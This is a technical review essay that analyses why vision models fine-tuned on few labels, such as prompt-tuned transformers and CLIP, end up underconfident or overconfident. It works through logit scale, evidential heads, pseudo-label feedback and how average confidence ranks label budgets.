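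They also trained on 500 images per class, the whole CIFAR-100 training set. Accuracy rose and the ECE fell, but only to roughly 0.4, and the model was still underconfident. This makes the finding more robust but weakens its connection to label scarcity. If underconfidence persists with 500 times as many labels, much of it must come from something else in the setup.

Short training is an obvious possible cause of the underconfidence. With batches of 64, fifty epochs on 100 images amount to only about 100 updates, which may leave the logits small. But the same schedule on 50,000 images amounts to about 39,000 updates, so too few updates can't be the whole explanation unless that experiment used a shorter schedule.

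### Evidence and vacuity

A model can have low confidence because several classes look about equally likely or because no class stands out strongly from the background. Softmax gives a single set of probabilities that doesn't distinguish these cases, so Pandey and colleagues replaced softmax with an evidential head, which does.

An evidential head turns each class's logit into a non-negative number called evidence, here by taking its exponential, $e_k = \exp(z_k)$. Every class also starts with one unit that doesn't depend on the image. For $K$ classes, the total, the probability of class $k$ and the vacuity $u$ are

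$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{K} (e_j + 1), \qquad p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

When there is no evidence for any class, $S$ equals $K$, every class has probability $1/K$, and the vacuity is 1. As evidence accumulates, $S$ grows and the vacuity falls towards zero. Vacuity therefore measures how little evidence there is in total, regardless of which classes it supports.

In one CIFAR-100 example, the model picked the right class with a confidence of 0.025 and a vacuity of 0.875. These two numbers imply a total $S$ of about 114, of which 100 are starting units and only 14 are evidence. The right class has about 1.9 units of evidence, roughly 15 times the average of 0.13 for the other 99 classes, but its confidence is low because the starting units make up most of the total. To reach a confidence of 0.8, it would need about 395 units of evidence, even if no other class had any.

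Most test images had similarly high vacuity. Pandey and colleagues conclude that the model is accurate because it orders the classes correctly, and underconfident because it assigns too little evidence to all of them. They infer that the adapted model underestimates how much its pretraining contributes to the new task, and compare it to an expert who becomes cautious outside their speciality. Their remedy gives more weight to prior knowledge, and it brought the ECE to 0.081 or below in every few-shot setting without changing any prediction.

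The split between correct order and weak scale fits the data well. The prior-knowledge explanation is less secure, partly because the example comes from the evidential model, not the softmax model whose calibration needs explaining. Without the starting units, the same evidence would give the right class a confidence of about 0.13 instead of 0.025. That is still low for a correct prediction, but most of the drop to 0.025 comes from how the evidential head is built.

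The evidential model's training also penalizes evidence for wrong classes, which lowers its confidence further. On CIFAR-100 its ECE ranged from 0.499 to 0.782, against 0.393 to 0.517 for softmax. When Pandey and colleagues switched the penalty off, the two models' ECEs differed by at most 0.015 at every label budget. The evidential model is therefore a fair stand-in for the softmax model's overall calibration when the penalty is off, but its vacuity values depend on a setting that the softmax model doesn't have.

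A second measure, dissonance, is meant to explain the accuracy. Dissonance is high when several classes have similar amounts of evidence, and it was mostly low. But by definition it can't exceed one minus the vacuity, so at a vacuity of 0.875 it is at most 0.125, whether the prediction is right or wrong. Low dissonance therefore adds little information when nearly all predictions lack evidence.

Pandey and colleagues also give two accounts of pretraining that are hard to reconcile. They first suggest that rich prior knowledge overshadows what the model learns from the few labels, and later that the model gives this prior knowledge too little weight. Their remedy doesn't show which is right, because any correction that widens the gaps between class scores would raise confidence. Temperature scaling, which makes no use of the idea of prior knowledge, also removed most of the error.

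### Underconfidence with plentiful labels

Pretrained models can be underconfident even when labels are abundant. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) reported that many leading image classifiers of the time, including vision transformers, tended to be underconfident, contrary to the usual view that large networks are overconfident.

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. The newer models had been pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, then fine-tuned on the standard 1,000. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they were more accurate than the older models but worse calibrated, because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, so its mean confidence was about 0.77 if it was underconfident at every confidence level.

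Hekler and colleagues then corrupted the photographs with blur, noise, fog and other distortions at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell as the distortions got worse, but the newer models' ECE fell too. Their confidence started below their accuracy and dropped more slowly, which narrowed the gap. An underconfident model can therefore look better calibrated on images it classifies less accurately. The same shift would make a well-calibrated model overconfident, as happened to many of the adapted CLIP models on unfamiliar images.

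ImageNet has about 1,300 labelled training images per class, so these results are weak evidence about fine-tuning on few labels. They make underconfidence after fine-tuning more plausible in general, but ConvNeXt's shortfall of about nine points is far smaller than the forty or fifty points that VPT produced on CIFAR-100.

Four of the datasets are biomedical and closer to what a typical small project would use. The smallest has 780 breast ultrasound images in two classes, and the others have 5,586 chest X-rays, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. Hekler and colleagues started from ImageNet-pretrained models, trained a new head first and then updated the whole network.

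The ImageNet pattern did not carry over. ConvNeXt and the older ResNet, both convolutional networks, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers on all four datasets. On corrupted skin images, calibration error rose with classification error for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues take this to mean that the newer models' unusual behaviour on ImageNet comes mainly from their training, especially pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, rather than from their architecture. They did not run the controlled experiments that would separate these causes.

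The biomedical comparison uses the ECE, so it can't show whether the medical models were overconfident or underconfident. Even the ultrasound set averages 390 images per class before any are set aside for testing, well above the few-label range of one to twenty-five. But the comparison does show that a calibration pattern found on web photographs can disappear when the same pretrained models are used on another kind of image.

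### Both errors at once in prompt-tuned CLIP

Sharifdeen and colleagues found that the same prompt-tuned CLIP models can be underconfident on the classes that had labels and overconfident on those that didn't. On new images of the trained classes, accuracy rose from 69.50% for zero-shot CLIP to 81.00% for CoOp, and the average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 3.58% to 6.35%.

The aircraft dataset accounts for much of the increase. CoOp's ECE was 25.70% on it and averaged 4.4% over the other ten datasets. On pet breeds it was 1.00%, lower than zero-shot CLIP's 2.25%. MaPLe's average ECE on the trained classes was 3.19%, also slightly lower than zero-shot CLIP's.

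Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026), in *M-PFT*, report the same double error across nine prompt-tuning methods. The methods' average ECE was 4.54% on trained classes, compared with 3.79% for zero-shot CLIP, and 5.98% on new classes, compared with 4.65%. This only partly replicates Sharifdeen and colleagues' work, because the two teams share an author and appear to have used the same measurements for CoOp. Averaging Sharifdeen and colleagues' CoOp results over the same ten datasets gives exactly the accuracy and ECE that Ahamed and colleagues list for CoOp, on both trained and new classes.

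The pattern also depends on the model. Ahamed and colleagues repeated the comparison with SigLIP, another model pretrained on images and captions. Tuning improved its average ECE on the trained classes from 4.64% to 2.75% but worsened it on new classes from 3.22% to 4.31%.

They propose a geometric cause for the underconfidence. Prompt tuning can crowd the text vectors of the trained classes together, and when two of them are nearly identical, no image can be much closer to one than to the other. For two classes whose text vectors are an angle $\theta$ apart, the logits can differ by at most

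$$2\tau \sin(\theta/2),$$

where $\tau$ is the number that multiplies the similarities, about 100 in CLIP. At an angle of one degree, the limit is about 1.7, which would cap confidence at about 0.85. At ten degrees it is about 17, which in practice caps nothing. The limit therefore matters directly only for classes whose text vectors almost coincide.

Some experimental evidence supports crowding as a cause. Adding a training term that pushes the text vectors apart lowered MaPLe's ECE on trained classes from 3.29% to 2.49%. But across datasets, Ahamed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between their measure of crowding and calibration error on these classes.

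Earlier studies suggest that most tuning methods make one of two errors much more than the other, either underconfidence on trained classes or overconfidence on new ones. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) reported both as general tendencies, using seven tuning methods and eleven datasets. CoOp had an average ECE of 2.95% on trained classes and 13.84% on new ones, while KgCoOp had 5.83% and 4.36%. KgCoOp keeps its learned prompts close to CLIP's hand-written ones, which seems to preserve calibration on new classes while holding confidence down on trained ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) found the same trade-off on photographs of cars. CoOp stayed well calibrated on trained classes but became overconfident on new ones, while KgCoOp was underconfident on trained classes and well calibrated on new ones.

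CoOp's average ECE of 2.95% across eleven datasets is less than half the 6.35% that Sharifdeen and colleagues measured, and its ECE was no higher than 6.47% on any dataset. The 25.70% they measured on aircraft may therefore reflect particular training settings more than CoOp itself.

Ahamed and colleagues also varied the label budget from 4 to 32 images per class. As the number of labels grew, the tuned models' ECE fell on trained classes and rose on new ones. If the error on trained classes is underconfidence, as their reliability diagrams suggest, then fewer labels made CLIP more underconfident on those classes. This is the most direct support in the CLIP work for a link between scarce labels and underconfidence, but the errors are typically a few points.

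One team, Pandey and colleagues, found the severe underconfidence, in the tens of points, in a transformer pretrained on class labels. When they tuned CLIP on CIFAR-100 instead, prompts left it fairly well calibrated and adapters made it mostly overconfident. The label-pretrained transformer also became overconfident when they updated all of its weights on one image per class.

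## What decides the direction of the error

A model fine-tuned on few labels can be either underconfident or overconfident. With one image per class, Pandey and colleagues' transformer was underconfident after prompt tuning and overconfident after full fine-tuning. The direction of the error depends on how large the logits are when training stops, compared with how accurate the model is on new images.

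### How one training step moves confidence

For an image whose true class is $y$, the cross-entropy loss is $\ell = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The gradient is the probability minus the target. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class true, it is −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. Training moves the logits against the gradient, so the true class's logit rises and the other two fall.

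The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is zero only when the predicted probabilities equal the targets. A one-hot target puts 1 on the true class and 0 on every other class, so the model would have to predict the true class with a probability of exactly 1. Softmax outputs 1 only when the true class's logit is infinitely larger than the others, so the gradient never reaches zero and training keeps widening the gap between the logits.

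The gradient shrinks as confidence in the true class rises. At a confidence of 0.99, the gradient on the true-class logit has a magnitude of only 0.01. If a two-class image starts with equal logits and training updates them directly with a learning rate of 1, the true class's logit lead grows by $2(1-p)$ at each step, where $p$ is its current probability. Confidence reaches 0.99 after about 50 steps and 0.999 after about 500. The lead grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps.

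### The same predictions at a different scale

A two-class model that gives its chosen class a logit lead of 1 on every test image has a confidence of 0.73. Multiplying all its logits by 5 raises the confidence to 0.993 without changing the accuracy. If the model is right on 80% of the images, this takes it from 7 percentage points of underconfidence to 19 points of overconfidence.

Confidence matches accuracy in this example when the multiplier is about 1.39. A model whose logits start small and grow is underconfident until it reaches that point and overconfident afterwards. The point is lower for a less accurate model. If the model were right on only 60% of the images, it would be 0.41. The same amount of training could therefore leave an accurate model underconfident and a less accurate one overconfident.

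With 100 classes, small changes in logit scale matter even more. Pandey and colleagues' model had a mean confidence of about 0.25 with five images per class on CIFAR-100. If the other 99 classes share the remaining probability equally, a confidence of 0.25 corresponds to a logit lead of 3.5. Matching the model's 77% accuracy would take a lead of 5.8, 1.7 times as large. Doubling the logits would give a confidence of 0.92. Real images vary, so this is only a rough guide, but it makes the dispute less surprising, because doubling the logits can turn about fifty points of underconfidence into fifteen points of overconfidence.

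### Why the logits keep growing

A training set is linearly separable if some linear classifier gets every image right. If one set of weights does so, any larger multiple of those weights does too, with a lower loss, so no finite weights minimise the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where training goes instead. After $t$ steps of gradient descent, the weights are

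$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}} \log t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t),$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is the fixed direction that separates the classes with the widest margin, and $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. They prove the same result for softmax with many classes. Late in training, the direction of the weights barely changes while their length keeps growing.

When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, its weight norm rose from 13.6 at epoch 50 to 27.5 at epoch 4,000. Over the same period, validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The network made fewer mistakes but was more confident in those that remained. Soudry and colleagues advise using validation error, not validation loss, to decide when to stop training, which is sensible for accuracy but does not limit overconfidence.

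The theorem applies to a linear classifier, or a network's last layer once its features stop changing, with a fixed learning rate and no regularisation. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the weights stop growing at a finite length because the increase in the penalty eventually outweighs any further reduction in the loss.

Few-label training sets meet the separability condition almost automatically. Four images from each CIFAR-100 class make 400 images, and the base-size vision transformer represents each one as a vector of 768 numbers. If the 400 vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is an exact linear combination of the others, then any set of 400 target outputs can be matched exactly, because this means solving 400 linear equations in 768 unknowns. So for each class $k$, there are weights $\mathbf{w}_k$ that output 1 on that class's four images and 0 on the other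 396. With these weights, every image's true class scores 1 higher than every other class, so all 400 images are classified correctly. This works for any labels, including random ones.

Separation often remains possible with more images than dimensions. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) describes a result by Cover for two classes whose labels are unrelated to the features. In large problems, the points are almost surely separable if there are fewer than two per dimension, and almost surely not if there are more. For 768 dimensions, the boundary is 1,536 images. Real labels depend on the features, which makes separation easier, and prompt tuning can make it easier still by reshaping the features.

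Gan and Wei's 400 labelled images and Pandey and colleagues' 500 are equally easy to separate, so separability can't explain why the two teams disagree. Separability does determine which way confidence moves if training on the labels continues.

### Overconfidence when the classes overlap

A model can be overconfident even when its training data aren't perfectly separable. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) shows this for logistic regression, the two-class version of a linear probe. Textbooks treat five or ten observations per feature as comfortable, but with 4,000 observations and 800 features, or five per feature, the fitted coefficients were typically about 1.5 times their true values. For an observation with true log-odds of 2, multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 raises the predicted probability from 0.88 to 0.95. The theory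 assumes independent features and a finite best fit, so it doesn't apply to separable data.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that the error has a consistent sign. Let $\hat f$ be the fitted probability, $d$ the number of features and $n$ the number of training examples. When $d/n$ is small,

$$p - P\bigl(Y = 1 \mid \hat f = p\bigr) \approx C_p \, \frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0,$$

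for every $p$ between 0.5 and 1. A model with ten times as many labels is therefore about a tenth as overconfident.

The error comes from both the length and the direction of the fitted weights. The length can be wrong, which changes the scale of the logits. The direction is partly wrong because the model has fitted some noise, so examples with the same predicted probability have different true probabilities. The average of these true probabilities is closer to one half than the prediction.

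The proof assumes Gaussian features, labels that follow a logistic model, no regularisation, and a dataset that grows in proportion to the number of features. Bai and colleagues tested the result without some of these assumptions by fitting a linear classifier to the raw pixels of five CIFAR-10 classes, with 25,000 images and 3,072 features, and the classifier was still overconfident. They also constructed a problem in which a fully fitted model is underconfident, by replacing the logistic function with another curve. In their simulation, the model was underconfident only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51.

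That result makes it unlikely that a simple linear head trained to the minimum of its loss would be underconfident by fifty points. But the theory describes models at that minimum, and a new head may be far from it after a few hundred small updates. With four images per class, $d/n$ is 1.9, and no finite minimum exists without regularisation. The theory predicts the direction in which training shifts confidence, but not how far a particular run will shift it.

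Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, had already found that a deep network became more overconfident when trained on CIFAR-100 with 50 images per class instead of the usual 500, mostly because accuracy dropped quickly while confidence stayed high. They argue that a network trained until it fits its training set perfectly becomes very confident on all images, however few it was trained on, whereas its accuracy depends heavily on that number.

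Zhao and colleagues also found underconfidence when they trained a network with 30% of its labels deliberately corrupted. Its validation accuracy peaked at epoch 61, compared with epoch 172 for clean labels, so training stopped before the network had fitted its training set. They call this early stop the main source of the underconfidence and argue that a large network shouldn't be underconfident after enough training. If that also holds for pretrained models, Pandey and colleagues' prompt-tuned transformer was either undertrained or limited by something other than its labels.

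### How the two set-ups differ

Gan and Wei's experiment and Pandey and colleagues' had little in common besides VPT and CIFAR-100.

| | Gan and Wei | Pandey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | CLIP's image encoder | Transformer pretrained on labelled images |
| Trained weights | 50 prompts per layer and a new head | Prompts and a new head |
| Training images | Labelled and pseudo-labelled | Labelled only |
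| Batch | 32 labelled and 32 unlabelled | 64 labelled |
| Updates | 15,000 | About 100 with one image per class, 400 with five |
| Passes over each labelled image | 1,200 with four images per class | 50 |
| Learning rate | 0.03, decreasing along a cosine curve | Not stated |

Gan and Wei trained for 30 epochs of 500 steps each, whatever the label budget, while Pandey and colleagues defined an epoch as one pass through the labelled images. The batch sizes and epochs imply that, at four or five images per class, Gan and Wei's model received about 38 times as many updates as Pandey and colleagues' model.

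How far the weights move depends on the learning rate as well as the number of updates, since one large step can move them as far as many small ones. Gan and Wei's learning rates add up to about 225 over the whole run. A 400-step run with the same schedule would add up to 6, and it would need a starting rate above 1 to make up the difference. Pandey and colleagues could have used a high rate, but the small logits suggest their training didn't move the new head very far.

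Learning rates from other studies can't fill the gap. Sharifdeen and colleagues used 0.005 with batches of 8 to tune CLIP's text prompts. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before softmax, so a small change in a text vector changes the logits a lot, and that rate is a poor guide to the rate for a new head. When Gan and Wei updated all of CLIP's image encoder, they searched only rates between 0.00001 and 0.0005, at least 60 times lower than their rate for prompts.

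The direction of the error also depends on a model's confidence before fine-tuning. A new head with small random weights gives each of 100 classes a probability near 0.01, and training has to raise confidence from there. CLIP with a text-based classifier starts from its zero-shot logits, which are already fairly well calibrated because CLIP learned their scale during pretraining, so even a very short run can leave it with reasonable confidence. This difference may account for much of the contrast between prompt-tuned CLIP and the underconfident transformer, but it doesn't apply to Gan and Wei, who trained a classifier on CLIP's image encoder alone.

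### Contrasts within one study

Comparisons within Pandey and colleagues' study avoid some of these differences. With one image per class on CIFAR-100, full fine-tuning reached 25.75% accuracy with an ECE of 0.118, and the reliability diagram showed overconfidence. VPT reached 48.63% accuracy with an ECE of 0.393, nearly all of it from underconfidence.

The fully fine-tuned model was more confident and less accurate than the prompt-tuned (VPT) model, and the error changed from underconfidence to overconfidence only because of both differences. The fully fine-tuned model's mean confidence was at most 0.38, the sum of its accuracy and its expected calibration error (ECE), while the VPT model's was about 0.09. If the fully fine-tuned model had matched VPT's accuracy at the same confidence, it would still have been underconfident by at least 11 percentage points.

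There is a simple reason why updating more weights can raise confidence faster. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the trained weights, and $\eta$ the learning rate. For a single image, one small step changes the logits by approximately

$$\Delta \mathbf{z} \approx -\eta\, J J^{\top} (\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{y}).$$

Only trained weights contribute to $JJ^{\top}$, and each contribution is non-negative. At the same learning rate, unfreezing the whole network therefore means each step can move the logits further towards the training labels. Full fine-tuning usually needs a lower rate, which cancels some of this difference. Pandey and colleagues don't state the rate for either method, so part of the contrast could come from the optimiser settings.

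The pattern is less orderly among methods that train a small share of the weights. With five images per class, the implied mean confidence was about 0.36 for bias tuning, 0.28 for adapters and 0.25 for VPT, with accuracies between 74% and 79%. All three confidences were far below the accuracies, but confidence depends on which weights a method trains as well as how many.

Good pretrained features can rank the classes correctly before training has made any logit large. As a baseline, Pandey and colleagues classified CIFAR-100 images by their cosine similarity to each class, without fine-tuning, and got 47.99% of them right, nearly as many as VPT did with one image per class. The baseline's ECE was even worse than VPT's. If the classifier used the cosines directly as logits, a large ECE was unavoidable. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so with 100 classes the highest possible confidence is about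 0.07, far below the baseline's accuracy.

Pandey and colleagues' CLIP results on the same dataset point the other way:

| Images per class | Prompts: accuracy | Prompts: ECE | Adapter: accuracy | Adapter: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.96% | 0.091 | 21.37% | 0.225 |
| 2 | 44.37% | 0.076 | 29.15% | 0.212 |
| 5 | 49.05% | 0.056 | 43.34% | 0.152 |

The adapters were worst calibrated with one image per class, where they were also least accurate. That fits what Zhao and colleagues saw in networks trained from scratch.

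These results don't isolate the effect of CLIP's pretraining, because which weights were trained and the starting scale changed along with it. VPT tunes the image side, while the prompt methods that Pandey and colleagues cite for CLIP mostly tune the text.

### How pseudo-labels feed confidence back

With true labels, mistakes limit how far the logits can grow. Return to the two-class model that has a logit lead of 1 on every image and is right on 80% of them. Suppose these are now training images, and training can change only the multiplier $s$ on the logits. The average loss is

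$$-0.8 \log \sigma(s) - 0.2 \log \sigma(-s),$$

where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ is the confidence. Its minimum is at $\sigma(s) = 0.8$, where confidence equals accuracy. Pushing $s$ higher lowers the loss a little on the 80% and raises it a lot on the 20%.

If the model's own predictions replace the true labels, every label matches the prediction, so the loss is just $-\log \sigma(s)$, which keeps falling as $s$ increases. The 20% of images that the model gets wrong no longer limit the logits, and they now raise confidence as much as the correct ones do.

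FixMatch is less extreme because the pseudo-label and the loss come from differently altered copies of the image. When the two predictions disagree, larger logits raise the loss, which restrains confidence somewhat. This restraint depends on whether the model is consistent, not whether it is right, so it doesn't affect a model that mistakes every otter for a seal however the image is distorted. The labelled images add little restraint once the model has fitted all 400 of them.

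The feedback also spreads from one image to others. Suppose an unlabelled image just passes Gan and Wei's threshold of 0.7. If its strongly altered copy also gets a confidence of 0.7, the gradient on the predicted class is −0.3. The update raises confidence on that image and on similar ones. Some that were just below the threshold now pass it, so the next batch has more pseudo-labels, which raise confidence again. The process slows only as confidence nears 1.

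Random errors in true labels lower a model's confidence. When similar images carry conflicting labels, the model can't fit them all, however it scales its logits. Zhao and colleagues prove for a simple two-class case that a linear classifier trained on labels with a 30% error rate ends up with a confidence of 0.7. Errors in pseudo-labels aren't random in this way, because the model tends to make the same mistake on similar images. Two training sets with the same share of wrong labels could therefore push confidence in opposite directions.

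Test-time prompt tuning has a similar problem because it minimises entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread across classes. For two classes with a logit lead of $m$ and a confidence of $p$, the derivative of the entropy with respect to $m$ is $-m\,p(1-p)$. This is negative whenever $m$ is positive, so lowering the entropy always widens the lead of the class the model already ranks first. At a confidence of 0.7, the gradient on the lead has a magnitude of about 0.18, compared with 0.3 for a pseudo-label. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) identifies this loss as the fundamental source of the calibration damage and criticises earlier remedies for keeping it and only reducing its side effects.

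The mechanism is convincing, but nobody has measured how much it contributes to Gan and Wei's result. They trained CLIP with VPT on the labelled images alone and got 64.18% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at N4, compared with 77.10% with FixMatch. However, they did not report the labelled-only model's confidence, which would show how the pseudo-labels affect confidence.

### Which explanation fits best

Small logits on top of good pretrained features explain most of the evidence for the underconfident models. With one image per class, the untrained cosine classifier was already as accurate as VPT. The models ranked the classes correctly, and with five images per class their logits were too small by a factor of less than two. Briefly training a new head would produce this pattern.

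Pandey and colleagues' run with 500 images per class is still the main evidence that short training is not the whole cause of underconfidence. The model stayed underconfident after probably more updates than Gan and Wei used. A low learning rate, strong weight decay, or something specific to the pretrained model, such as the scale of its features, could keep the logits small even after that many updates. Reporting training accuracy and loss would make it easy to check Zhao and colleagues' explanation for underconfidence, that training stops before the model fits its training set.

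Long training and pseudo-labels both push Gan and Wei's model towards overconfidence, and the published results can't show how much each contributed. CLIP's pretraining seems a less likely cause, since prompt-tuned CLIP was close to calibrated on the same dataset. Gan and Wei also ran their pipeline on a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is closer to Pandey and colleagues' model. With FixMatch, it reached 87.05% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at N4. They again reported accuracy without confidence, but the high accuracy suggests that this model did not stay as underconfident as Pandey and colleagues' VPT models, which seldom made a prediction with confidence above 0.8. Only images with a confidence of at least 0.7 contribute pseudo-labels, so a model that underconfident would have learned little from its unlabelled images. Better features could also account for some of the accuracy.

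A small set of runs could settle most of this. They would train VPT with a new head on CIFAR-100 at N4 and independently vary the pretrained model (CLIP's image encoder or a transformer pretrained on labels), the length of training (400 or 15,000 updates at the same learning rate), and whether pseudo-labels are used. That makes eight combinations, or 40 runs with five random seeds each. Gan and Wei's FixMatch run took about two and a half hours on one graphics card, so all 40 would take a little over two days, since half of them are short. Each run should record mean confidence and accuracy on the training and test images throughout, because final values alone wouldn't show when confidence overtook accuracy.

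If training length determines the direction of the error, long runs without pseudo-labels should end up overconfident with either pretrained model. If pseudo-labels determine it, those runs should stay underconfident, and only runs with pseudo-labels should become overconfident. If the pretrained model matters most, the two pretrained models should differ under identical training. The factors could also interact, since the feedback from pseudo-labels can't start until the model is fairly confident and some images pass the threshold.

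Choosing settings needs care. Pandey and colleagues had only 200 extra labelled images for this on CIFAR-100. Selecting by accuracy can leave the logit scale almost unconstrained. Selecting on a larger labelled set would violate the assumption that labels are scarce, and it can change the result. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) compared fine-tuned text classifiers with a commercial model at different label budgets. On one dataset, the tuned language model narrowly overtook the commercial one, but not when its settings had to be chosen within the label budget.

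Full fine-tuning and VPT work best at very different learning rates, so the effect of the number of trained weights needs a separate comparison. Stopping both at the same training loss would control for how quickly each one fits the labels. If full fine-tuning were still more overconfident on test images, the cause would be the features it had changed rather than how fast its logits grew.

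## Why average confidence can put label budgets in the wrong order

A model can be far too confident, or far too unsure, at every label budget, and its average confidence can still rank the budgets correctly. Whether the ranking is correct depends on how the gap between confidence and accuracy changes from one budget to the next.

### The gap condition

By definition, mean confidence is accuracy plus the confidence gap. Let $a$ be accuracy and $g$ the gap, with subscripts $S$ and $L$ for a smaller and a larger label budget. The smaller budget has the higher mean confidence, and so looks easier, when $a_S + g_S > a_L + g_L$, which rearranges to

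$$g_S - g_L > a_L - a_S.$$

More labels normally make a model more accurate. When they do, average confidence reverses the order of two budgets only if the gap (average confidence minus accuracy) is larger at the smaller budget by more than the difference in accuracy. This is true whether the models are overconfident or underconfident. If the larger budget is 2 points more accurate, gaps of +10 points at the smaller budget and +6 at the larger reverse the order, and so do gaps of −20 and −24. A gap that is the same at every budget never reverses it.

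In Gan and Wei's experiments on CIFAR-100, FixMatch with VPT had a test accuracy of 84.05% at N25 and 86.17% at N100. If the model is overconfident by 2.12 points more at N25 than at N100, its average confidence is the same at both budgets, so N25 looks as easy as N100. With any more overconfidence, N25 looks easier. In their other results, this accuracy gap depends heavily on the training method.

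| Training on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy at N25 | Accuracy at N100 | Extra overconfidence at N25 needed to tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, labelled images only | 80.23% | 84.45% | 4.22 points |
| CLIP, FixMatch | 84.05% | 86.17% | 2.12 points |
| ImageNet-21k transformer, FixMatch | 90.69% | 91.43% | 0.74 points |

Unlabelled images and better pretrained features both raise accuracy more at the smaller label budget than at the larger one. This narrows the accuracy gap, so a smaller difference in calibration can reverse the order of average confidence. FixMatch's accuracy on CLIP differs by 6.95 points between N4 and N25, so reversing their order would take more than three times as much extra overconfidence as reversing the order of N25 and N100.

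The 2.12-point margin comes from test accuracy, but Gan and Wei don't state which images their confidence graph covers. If it covers the unlabelled training images, the relevant margin is the accuracy difference on those images. Suppose the unlabelled pool also contained the labelled images with their labels hidden, making up 5% of the pool at N25 and 20% at N100. If the model got all of them right and matched its test accuracy on the rest, its accuracy over the pool would be about 84.8% at N25 and 88.9% at N100, a margin of about 4.1 points.

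### Poor calibration with the right order

Pandey and colleagues' prompt-tuned models were underconfident by tens of points, yet their mean confidence seems to have risen with every increase in labels. The table compares the implied means for CIFAR-100 and Food101. Pandey and colleagues didn't publish these means, so each is estimated as accuracy minus ECE, which assumes every group of predictions is underconfident.

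| Images per class | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: implied mean confidence | Food101: accuracy | Food101: implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.6% | 0.09 | 35.7% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 64.5% | 0.15 | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 76.8% | 0.25 | 65.6% | 0.23 |
| 10 | 80.7% | 0.31 | 71.6% | 0.27 |
| 20 | 82.6% | 0.34 | 74.9% | 0.29 |

Food101 is the harder test because the model's average confidence fell further below its accuracy with every increase in labels, as ECE rose from 0.263 to 0.460. A widening gap of this kind can put label budgets in the wrong order, but here accuracy always grew faster than the gap. Between 10 and 20 images per class, accuracy grew by 3.3 points and the gap by 1.6.

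The assumption doesn't have to hold exactly. If some groups are overconfident, the exact relation is

$$\text{mean confidence} = \text{accuracy} - \text{ECE} + 2\,E_{\text{over}},$$

where $E_{\text{over}}$ is the part of the ECE that comes from overconfident groups. The figures in the table are therefore lower bounds. To reverse the order of the two largest budgets, $E_{\text{over}}$ would have to be larger at 10 images per class than at 20, by about 1.6 points on CIFAR-100 or 0.9 on Food101. That seems unlikely for models that seldom gave a confidence above 0.8.

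Average confidence can also put budgets in the wrong order when a model is underconfident. Pandey and colleagues' evidential model replaces softmax with a measure of evidence for each class. When the budget on Food101 grew from 5 to 10 images per class, its accuracy rose from 65.1% to 70.9%, but its ECE also rose, from 0.536 to 0.673. Subtracting ECE from accuracy gives an implied mean confidence that fell from about 0.12 to 0.04, which makes the larger budget look much harder.

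The likely cause is the penalty on evidence for wrong classes. Pandey and colleagues found that the best strength for this penalty varied with the label budget, and the strength strongly affects confidence. On CIFAR-100 without the penalty, the implied average confidence rises from 0.05 at one image per class to 0.34 at twenty. At a strength of 100, it stays between 0.01 and 0.04 and dips slightly after five images per class, although accuracy rises from 50% to 83%. Tuning a setting separately for each budget can therefore change the gap enough to hide the effect of the labels.

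### Why the gap changes with the budget

One reason is that the model trains longer on each label when there are fewer labels. Gan and Wei used the same number of updates at every budget, so the model saw each labelled image 1,200 times at N4, 192 at N25 and 48 at N100. With the 10,000 labelled images of N100, the model is also more likely to keep getting some wrong, and those errors keep its confidence lower. Both effects would make the gap larger at smaller budgets.

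By contrast, Pandey and colleagues increased the number of updates with the label budget, from about 100 at one image per class on CIFAR-100 to 1,600 at twenty. This gave the logits more time to grow at larger budgets, so some of the correct ordering in their results may come from longer training.

Mean confidence also cannot exceed 100%, so a model with 84.05% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 15.95 points, and one with 86.17% by at most 13.83. These limits differ by 2.12 points, which is exactly the difference in overconfidence at which N25 and N100 have the same mean confidence. As both models approach certainty, their mean confidences converge, and a small difference in training can decide which is higher.

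Confidence also changes less with the logits as it approaches 1. With two classes, raising the predicted class's logit lead from 1 to 2 raises confidence from 0.73 to 0.88, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds less than 0.005. It is unclear whether Gan and Wei's models were that confident, since a threshold of 0.95 worked poorly for them.

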